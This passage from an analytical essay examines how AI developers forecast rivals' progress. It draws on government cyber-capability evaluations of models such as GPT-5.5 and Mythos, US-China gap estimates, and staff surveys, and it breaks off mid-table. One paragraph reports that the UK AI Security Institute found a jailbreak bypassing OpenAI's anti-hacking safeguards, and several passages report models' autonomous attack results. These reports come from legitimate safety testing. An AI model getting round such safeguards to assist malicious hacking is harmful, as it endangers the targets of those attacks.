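The leak also points to a problem with using markets as a baseline for outsiders' forecasts, because many people at a company know its launch date in advance and could bet on it. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes insider trading on military matters as rampant on Polymarket. But a suspicious bet isn't proof of insider trading. After The New York Times raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate elections, Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, examined the trader's wider history and found other possible explanations.

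Insider trading would probably make prices more accurate, but it would change what they measure. If OpenAI's employees were buying contracts on OpenAI's next model, the price would partly reflect the company's private forecast. Comparing the price with the date OpenAI announced would then test how far its announcements differ from what its staff know, rather than how well outsiders can predict OpenAI.

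## How well do developers forecast their rivals?

Logan Graham's forecast about Mythos is the best-documented forecast by a developer about its rivals, because it gave a range of dates and concerned an ability that a government body was already testing.

### The Mythos forecast

On April 7, 2026, Graham told Axios that other companies would release models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

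On April 30 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes two comparisons with Mythos Preview. In one, the models had to break into small test systems and retrieve hidden text. On the hardest of four levels, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%.

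The other comparison used a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No other model had completed it. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better, since two models that each had a 25% chance of success per run would get different totals about four times in five.

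By these results, a similar model came out within 23 days of the forecast. The forecast error is −5.2 months measured from the earliest date Graham gave and −17.2 months from the latest. Since Anthropic already had Mythos, the self-rival asymmetry is at least +5.2 months. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

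### A stronger version of Mythos

AISI's first results for Mythos came from an early version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the simulated company network attack in six of ten runs. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
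|---|---|---|
| Hardest short tasks | 68.6% (early version) | 71.4% |
| Company network, first report | 3 of 10 (early version) | 2 of 10 |
| Company network, later report | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system, later report | 3 of 10 (newer version) | 0 of 10 |

The later results favor Mythos, but they aren't enough on their own to show that it is the better model. Two equally good models would differ by three or more runs out of ten on the company network about a quarter of the time.

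Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw). It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The newer version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Anthropic had given its partners the newer version on April 7, so Graham presumably had that version in mind.

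These figures make Graham's forecast look much better. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a company on the trend would reach the same level in early November, just inside his range. But OpenAI was already ahead of the trend. If it stayed two or three months ahead, it would match Mythos in August or early September, four or five months after the forecast. Graham's earliest date would have been only one or two months too late.

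Epoch AI's estimates are very uncertain. Its 90% range is three to 13 months ahead of trend for Mythos and one to five months ahead for GPT-5.5. At the extremes of these ranges, OpenAI could have been from two months ahead of Anthropic to 12 months behind.

Other analysts had found no gap. In May, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos 0.75 months ahead of trend on hacking tests and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. That analysis used AISI's results for the early version and relied heavily on CyberGym, which tests whether models can use known flaws to crash programs. Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI regards the test as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

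AISI's short tasks have the same problem. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead should manage tasks about 2.4 times as long. But AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Mythos solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and needed a larger computing budget for the sixth. These tasks were too easy to show a six-month lead, so GPT-5.5's nearly equal scores are weaker evidence against Graham than they first appeared.

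### What counts as similar?

Graham's forecast covered several abilities. Mythos could both find flaws in software and write exploits for them, and rivals may have been much closer to matching it on one than on the other.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits but was less sure that it was one in finding flaws. The organizations with early access reported many more flaws than usual, but they were also spending far more to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked program that moves data between computers, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier AI tools. When Graham spoke, a rival may already have had a model that found flaws similarly well.

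The word "release" is ambiguous too. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and gave only vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, so someone could argue that it hadn't released the model's hacking abilities. However, AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

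The table shows how Graham's error changes with the definition. The error is measured from the earliest date in his range, which makes it as small as possible.

| What a rival must have | When a rival had it | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill at finding flaws | Possibly before April 7 | −6 or lower |
| A similar model in private | Reportedly almost finished on April 7 | About −6 |
| Equal scores in AISI's first comparison | By April 30 | −5.2 or lower |
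| Equal skill at writing exploits, in a released model | August or September, if OpenAI stayed as far ahead of trend | −1 to −2 |

Every row suggests that Graham underrated Anthropic's closest rival, but the last row is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong by several months. OpenAI's decision in August to confine Astra over its possible hacking abilities makes the extrapolated date plausible. But Astra was still an internal model, so the decision doesn't show when OpenAI released anything equal to Mythos.

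A later joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, the American testing center, doesn't settle the date either. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported in July that four publicly released closed models had completed the company network attack. The best two did so in six and seven of ten runs, which equals or beats the newer version of Mythos. The assessment doesn't name the models, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 by then, so the best scores could be Anthropic's own.

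### Why did the forecast miss?

The error could have arisen because Anthropic knew more about its own progress than about its rivals' progress. It had just seen its own model get about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. According to Moore and Healy's theory, a developer in that position assumes that its rivals are progressing more normally. A rival on the trend would have needed about seven months to catch up, which is close to the bottom of Graham's range.

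But Anthropic had reasons to expect a shorter lead. On the day of the forecast, Axios wrote that OpenAI and other large companies were already working on models with similar capabilities. Platformer pointed out that Mythos's hacking skills came from the same general improvements every other developer was pursuing, not from special training. If Anthropic had no secret method, its rivals were less likely to take unusually long to catch up.

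Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, soon gave a much shorter estimate. Info-Tech Research Group reports that on May 5 he said other American developers were one to three months behind Mythos. The midpoint of his range is two months, compared with 12 months for Graham's. AISI had published its first comparison five days earlier, so Amodei may have revised his view because of it.

If so, Amodei may have corrected too far. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI was four or five months behind, so Amodei would have overrated it by at least a month. Graham and Amodei worked for the same company and spoke only four weeks apart, but they probably erred in opposite directions, so it is risky to infer from a single statement how a whole company forecasts.

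Jack Clark said in mid-April that other companies would soon have equally capable models, which was also closer to Amodei's view than to Graham's. Graham was warning the security industry, and a range starting at six months may have seemed urgent enough. Anthropic's private estimate could have differed from all three.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

American and Chinese developers describe each other's progress more often than that of rivals in their own country. Most of their statements are about how many months Chinese models trail American ones, a gap that several organizations measure.

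| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| AISI | Hacking skills of open and leading closed models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

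The Decoder reports the AISI figures. The rows about open-weight models aren't strictly about China, but Chinese developers make the strongest ones. Epoch AI's recent figure therefore suggests that the best Chinese models were about four months behind on average in 2026, half the gap CAISI found in April.

CAISI calculates an ability score for each model from how often it solves tasks of different difficulty, which is how examiners compare students who have answered different questions. Epoch AI combines a different set of tests, which could easily change the estimated gap by several months.

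Estimates of a rival's lag also depend on how the months are counted. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer varies with which earlier model the analyst compares with the newcomer, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Suppose the best American models score 45 in January and 60 in April, and a Chinese model scores 50 in July. The Chinese model could be six months behind, counting from the January model it beats, or three months behind, counting from the April model it falls short of. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 50 in February, which makes the gap five months. scaling01 prefers fitting a smooth line, but even then a developer's estimate could differ from an analyst's by two or three months without either making a mistake.

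Percentages are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of a 9% performance gap in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind.

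A model can score only a few percent lower than a rival and still be many months behind it. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored about 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on a set of science questions (90% against 96%). But it got two and a half times as many questions wrong, and developers can spend months removing the last few errors.

### What American developers said about China

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a CNBC podcast that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind". Gülen (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, adds that Hassabis thought they were closer than expected one or two years before. His estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, but it would also be consistent with four or 11. His remark about earlier expectations is more useful because it suggests that people in the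 West had underrated Chinese developers, though he was speaking from memory.

Amodei gave a more precise estimate at the same event in May. He said Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's and would catch up in that time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. His estimate of the current gap agreed with CAISI's estimate of eight months, published four days earlier. It put Chinese models further behind than Epoch AI's estimate of four months did, and it overlapped with the top of AISI's range for hacking.

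He was also forecasting that a Chinese model would match Mythos between November 2026 and May 2027. The first serious test came on July 16, when Beijing's Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027.

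Whether K3 was that strong depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, judged it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 seven weeks earlier, so on this measure China was about two months behind.

K3's results on narrower tests were mixed. The Decoder reports that K3 ranked first for building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking based on people's votes for the result they prefer. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

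Experts were just as divided. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the conventional belief in a gap of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He added that the gap had shrunk in months, but that each month now brought more progress. If so, a Chinese company could be fewer months behind than before without narrowing the gap in ability.

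Hacking skill matters most for Amodei's forecast. K3, a Chinese model, completed the company network attack in one of ten runs. If a single completion counts as reaching the milestone, K3 reached it just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, almost four months before the earliest date Amodei forecast.

K3 was much weaker by other measures. It reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and about 22 for the early version of Mythos. The joint assessment also tested whether models could turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser into full exploits, which let an attacker run any program on the target. The best models succeeded with 20 of the 41 on average, and K3 with none. So K3 wasn't similar to Mythos in the skill where Mythos stood out most, and its release didn't contradict Amodei's range.

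Distillation complicates forecasts like Amodei's, because a follower's progress depends partly on what the leader releases. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training on millions of exchanges with American models. If this training helps them much, Anthropic could lengthen its lead by keeping Mythos private, and its forecast of China's progress would have to account for its own release decisions.

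Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the same month as Amodei's remarks, argued that stopping chip smuggling and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for America, according to HODL FM. The largest gap in Epoch AI's record since 2023 is 14 months, which is shorter than most of that range. Governments may not adopt the policies the forecast depends on, and a shorter lead would prove it wrong only if they did.

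### What Chinese developers said about themselves

Senior Chinese researchers have sometimes been pessimistic about their chances against American rivals. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, someone asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders in the next three to five years. Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, answered "Below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic (Liu, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*).

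Lin's main reason was computing power. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers estimated America's computing infrastructure to be ten to 100 times the size of China's. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) says Lin's forecast was about overtaking companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs, which is narrower than overtaking them by any means.

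Nobody can score this forecast until at least 2029, and one result will be weak evidence of how good it was. If we take Lin's figure as 20% and a Chinese company overtakes, a forecaster who said 50% will have given that outcome 2.5 times the probability Lin did. If none does, Lin will have given the correct outcome 1.6 times the other forecaster's probability. Epoch AI's finding that American companies have built every leading model since 2023 makes a low figure reasonable, but doesn't show whether it should be 5% or 30%.

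At the same meeting, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Yao sounded much more optimistic than Lin, but he gave no probability, and something with a 15% chance also "could" happen. So the two forecasts may not conflict.

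Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned the meeting that China's gap with America might be widening. In June he predicted that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The two statements could both be true, because a Chinese model arriving in late December would be almost nine months behind Mythos, which is longer than Epoch AI's seven-month average.

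Chinese companies tend to be more favorable to themselves when they describe a model they are releasing. The mildest example is DeepSeek's estimate that V4 was three to six months behind. DeepSeek claimed less than its published test results would have supported, since CAISI calculated that those results put V4 level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek's estimate was still more favorable than CAISI's own, though Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models falls within DeepSeek's range.

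Moonshot made a bolder claim. Gordon reports that the company said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind both. The claim had some basis, because K3 did win some tests. But a company that can choose its tests will usually find some that favor it, and it would probably choose those tests even if it were ahead.

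### Do followers err differently from leaders?

The table compares each testable statement with the best available measurements. Some statements are forecasts, and others are estimates of the current gap, which are easier to get right.

| Date (2026) | Who | Statement | Measurement or outcome | Judgment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lin, Alibaba | Under 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking in 3 to 5 years | Due 2029 to 2031 | Unknown |
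| January | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | China is months behind | 7 months on average since 2023 | About right, but vague |
| April | Graham, Anthropic | Others match Mythos in 6 to 18 months | 3 weeks on AISI's first tests, perhaps 4 to 5 months at writing exploits | Underrated |
| April | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months behind | 8 months (CAISI), about 4 (Epoch AI) | Underrated or about right |
| May | Amodei, Anthropic | American rivals 1 to 3 months behind | Level on AISI's first tests, perhaps 4 to 5 months behind at writing exploits | Possibly overrated |
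| May | Amodei, Anthropic | China 6 to 12 months behind | 8 months (CAISI), about 4 (Epoch AI) | About right or underrated |
| June | Tang, Z.ai | Chinese model equal to Mythos by the end of 2026 | Due December 31 | Unknown |
| July | Moonshot | K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol | Behind it overall (Artificial Analysis) | Underrated |

More of the judgments underrate rivals than overrate them, as we would expect from the psychological studies. But only Graham's forecast was clearly wrong, and the only judgment that may have overrated rivals came from the same company a month later. The count also depends on whose measurements we use, because Amodei was right about China and DeepSeek overrated itself by CAISI's figures, while DeepSeek was right and Amodei underrated China by Epoch AI's.

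The evidence doesn't show that followers err in a different direction from leaders. Anthropic's Graham overestimated the company's lead, and DeepSeek may have underestimated how far behind it was. Both errors produce a positive asymmetry.

The statements seem to differ more because of what the speaker was doing. Companies announcing a new model compared it favorably with their rivals' models. Researchers at the Beijing meeting were discussing a chip shortage and sounded gloomy. Lin's pessimism could also be a case of underrating oneself at something hard, as people did in the experiments on difficult quizzes, or it could be a sound judgment about computing power.

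DeepSeek and Moonshot were also answering a different kind of question from Lin. They were estimating where they stood against models they could test, while Lin was estimating the chance of an event years away. A company could slightly overrate its current position and still be realistic about its long-term chances. A fair comparison of leaders with followers would require both to answer the same question at the same time.

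Within about two months of each other, Amodei, the head of an American developer, and Tang, the co-founder of a Chinese one, each forecast when a Chinese model would match Mythos. Amodei's range, counted from May 5, runs from early November 2026 to early May 2027, while Tang gave the end of December 2026 as the latest date. The forecasts overlap for about eight weeks, and a matching model in that period would make both right. If one arrived in February 2027, Amodei would be right and Tang would have been too optimistic about China. AISI could test this by running the best Chinese models on its two simulated attacks. The newer version of Mythos completed one attack in six of ten runs and the other in three of ten.

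## What do surveys of researchers and company staff show?

Statements like Graham's come from a few senior people who know that investors, customers and governments are listening. Surveys reach thousands of researchers and employees who aren't speaking for their companies. Most of these surveys have asked only about AI in general, but one from 2016 came fairly close to having people compare their own work with everyone else's.

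### Researchers on their own fields

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine learning researchers estimated in several ways when AI would match people. One question was directly about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave this a 50% chance within 40 years.

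The survey also used an indirect method from the economist Robin Hanson. Researchers named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then considered the distance between where the area stood when they started and human-level ability at its tasks, and estimated how much of that distance it had covered. If an area has covered a fraction f in t years, then at the same pace it needs another t × (1 − f) ÷ f years. For a researcher who has worked in an area for ten years, this gives:

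| Share of the distance covered | Years still to go |
|---|---|
| 5% | 190 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 50% | 10 |

The method would match the median direct answer only if this researcher's area had covered 20% of the distance. According to AI Impacts, Hanson found that the method implied much longer timelines than direct questions did. AI Impacts plotted the dates implied by its own respondents' answers but didn't summarize them in a single number, so the evidence for the pattern comes mainly from Hanson.

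People seem less optimistic about the work they know best, which at face value is the opposite of the planning fallacy. But the two questions differ in method as well as subject. The indirect method has people use a track record, as Buehler and colleagues' observers did, and it assumes a constant pace. Suppose an area covered 20% of the distance in ten years. At that pace, the rest would take 40 more years. If the pace instead doubles every ten years, the area will cover another 40% in the next ten years and the last 40% in five, for a total of 15 more years. A researcher who expects progress to speed up could therefore give both answers without contradiction.

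Researchers may also know about difficulties in their own area that outsiders overlook. Someone who works on robot hands knows how often the hands drop things, but may assume that machine translation is nearly solved. To separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the method, a survey could ask robotics and translation researchers about progress in each other's fields.

Researchers in the 2016 survey also made different forecasts for their own work and for work in general. The median researcher expected AI to have an even chance of replacing AI researchers in 50 years, ten years later than for machines that can do every task. These forecasts are inconsistent, since AI research is one of those tasks. Part of the explanation is that people give much later dates when asked about occupations. They put the automation of all occupations 90 years away.

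Comparing forecasts for different occupations avoids that problem. The researchers expected AI to replace truck drivers in 10 years, retail salespeople in 13.5 and surgeons in 30, all well before it replaced AI researchers. AI research may be harder to automate than surgery, or people may find it easier to see what is difficult about their own job. Asking surgeons the same questions would help show which explanation is right.

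Later surveys found the same contradiction between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of being able to automate every occupation by 2116. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The main results don't include a comparison with researchers' own subfields, so it is unclear whether Hanson's pattern also persisted.

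These surveys are also too imprecise to detect the differences that matter between developers. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by 13 years between two surveys about a year apart, while developers usually measure their leads in months.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2023 survey for assuming that researchers have privileged knowledge that lets them predict the future. It cites sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If so, company staff should give wider ranges for their own models than outsiders do. The paper's own survey of 4,260 AI researchers can't test this because it asked about risks and benefits instead of dates.

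### Company staff and other experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members make forecasts about AI every month. When the panel began in 2025, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

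Industry experts weren't noticeably more optimistic than the panel's other experts. In the first three rounds, the organizers compared each pair of expert groups on the questions about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A percentage based on 20 people can easily be wrong by 20 points, so these employees could differ substantially from everyone else without the results showing it.

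Experts differed much more from the public, who predicted less progress in 71% of cases. For example, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public expected AI to master the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030.

One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. Experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The organizers at first reported these as the probability of each scenario, but critics pointed out that they were predicted vote shares. A forecaster who expects a borderline result that 30% of panelists will call rapid should answer 30%, however confident they are of that result. The organizers corrected the wording of their report in December 2025.

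Critics also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious and that the survey had no slower option. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that this scenario would still be the best match for people who expected slower progress. The programming part looks less ambitious now that METR has reported a 27-hour time horizon, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs. Both problems make the numbers hard to interpret, but they matter less for comparing groups, because every group answered the same question.

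*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, also found that company staff made fairly similar forecasts to other groups. It compared academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters, the general public and employees of AI companies that develop frontier models. The median respondent in every group expected AI to become substantially more capable by 2030 but US economic growth to be only 2.5% a year. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

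### Anthropic asks its own staff

Anthropic found a much wider gap between its employees and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean-language summary, describes the method. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. Participants estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

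Some differences in method could have affected the result. Only half of the US adults answered questions about 2030, while the rest answered about 2027. Adults could also choose "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. Staff didn't have that option but could skip questions. These differences could not explain the whole gap. Even if 21% of adults had chosen "don't know" on the Nobel question and all of them had answered yes instead, the share expecting a discovery would have risen only to about 52%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a discovery.

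The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Staff may expect more because AI helps them more at work. Among staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work. More than half of staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought this about their own jobs.

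So staff agreed less about whether AI would do their own jobs than about whether it would make a Nobel-level discovery. Similarly, the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would replace them later than it would replace surgeons. But the staff's two answers are consistent, because AI could make one great discovery and still be unable to do most of an engineer's work.

Anthropic also used an economic model to calculate what each person's answers implied about US growth in 2030. The median result was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for US adults. When Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts directly, the median was 2.5% among both AI company employees and the public. Much of the difference could come from the model, so the 17.1% doesn't show that Anthropic's staff expect the economy to grow that fast.

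### Why staff might expect faster progress

People who already expect fast progress are probably more likely to join an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leading a charitable funder's research team, which investigated whether powerful AI would come soon and advance quickly. Carlsmith then took a job at Anthropic. This is only one example, but it shows how someone can form views about AI timelines long before seeing a company's internal results.

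By a rough calculation, for this selection to explain the whole gap, US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to work at Anthropic as those who didn't, if Anthropic recruited from US adults in general. But it mostly recruits people who follow AI closely. If 60% of that group already expected the discovery, the ratio would need to be only about seven.

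Some people join AI companies for the money. Axios reported in August 2026 that Amodei was worried about people joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and that job candidates faced a blunt question about money. Someone who joins for the pay needn't believe that AI will advance quickly, which would weaken the selection for that belief. But employees who own shares have a financial stake in the technology, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn against trusting assessments from people with such a stake.

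Staff also influence one another. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Amodei leads Anthropic through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. If employees take their timelines from the same essays, their errors will be similar, and surveying more of them will add little information. If the errors of any two employees had a correlation of just 0.05, the average of 1,334 answers would be about as reliable as the average of 20 independent ones.

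Staff may also be right because they have seen unreleased models. The surveys can't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of selection or shared beliefs. Groups can also differ widely without one being better informed. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74 years.

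A company could learn more by asking recruits for forecasts on their first day and again a year later. If recruits were already as optimistic as the rest of the staff when they arrived, selection would probably explain the optimism. If they became more optimistic only after joining, they would have acquired that optimism at work, from the models or from their colleagues.

### Who has been more accurate?

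Nobody seems to have scored forecasts by company staff and outsiders on the same questions. The available results cover mixed groups of forecasters, who have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it.

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 survey respondents, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for five tests and for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

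| What they forecast | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of three developers | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

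The forecasts were very close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, when the developers' actual combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion a year. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Staff who could see their own company's sales might have done better, but they weren't a separate group in the results.

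People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. So a company whose staff have short timelines won't necessarily forecast the next year better or worse than outsiders.

The expert panel made a larger error. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

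That comparison somewhat exaggerates their mistake. As a reader pointed out, there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved just one, but they had solved three different problems between them. A few lucky successes could therefore have made a large difference. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI on three other tests in an earlier study by the institute, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

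Developers erred in the opposite direction on their own milestones: Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg all gave dates that were too early. But their forecasts were about code in real companies, human-level engineers and superhuman intelligence, while the panels mostly forecast test scores. AI can do well on a test long before it can do the corresponding job, so both groups could have forecast one accurately and the other poorly.

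### The question that surveys haven't asked

Even perfectly scored surveys wouldn't show whether developers misjudge their rivals. Suppose the public expects a milestone in 2035. An Anthropic employee who expects every frontier developer to reach it in 2028 disagrees with the public by seven years but doesn't think Anthropic is ahead. Another employee might expect Anthropic to reach it in 2034, only a year before the public's date, but believe Anthropic has a two-year lead because they expect OpenAI to reach it in 2036.

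Questions about "AI" in general can't distinguish between these employees, because the answers are forecasts of when the first developer will reach a milestone. An answer is a self-forecast, with no date for other developers, if the employee expects Anthropic to be first, and a rival forecast if they expect OpenAI to be. The Nobel question doesn't show which company the 91% had in mind.

No published survey of company staff appears to have asked which developer will lead, or to have collected matched dates for an employee's own company and its rivals. A suitable question would be:

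> For each of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, in what month do you think it will first have a 50% chance of having a model, released or not, with a time horizon of at least 100 hours on METR's tests? In what months will the chance reach 10% and 90%?

Employees of all four companies would answer anonymously on the same day. An outside organization such as METR would later have to test the companies' internal models to find the real dates. Wording effects like those in the AI Impacts surveys should mostly cancel out when calculating how far ahead employees believe their own company is.

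The survey would be useful even before anyone reached the milestone. Suppose Anthropic's staff think they are four months ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff think they are three months ahead of Anthropic. If Anthropic's real lead is L months, the self-rival asymmetry is 4 − L months for its staff and 3 + L months for OpenAI's. These add up to seven months whatever L is, so at least one company's staff must be overrating their position.

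Only the real dates would show which company's staff were further off. Until those are known, employees of Google DeepMind and xAI could provide a rough check, because they would have dated the same milestone for both companies without working for either. If they expected Anthropic and OpenAI to reach it at about the same time, that would suggest that both companies' staff were overrating their own company's position.

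## Do public forecasts show what developers believe?

Executives have plenty of reasons to publicly forecast something other than their best guess, because investors, recruits, customers and governments are listening and don't all reward the same answer. Employees have little reason to do this in an anonymous survey.

### What each audience rewards

| Audience | What the developer wants from it | Forecasts that help | Effect on the lead it claims |
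|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money at a high valuation | Fast progress, distant rivals | Longer |
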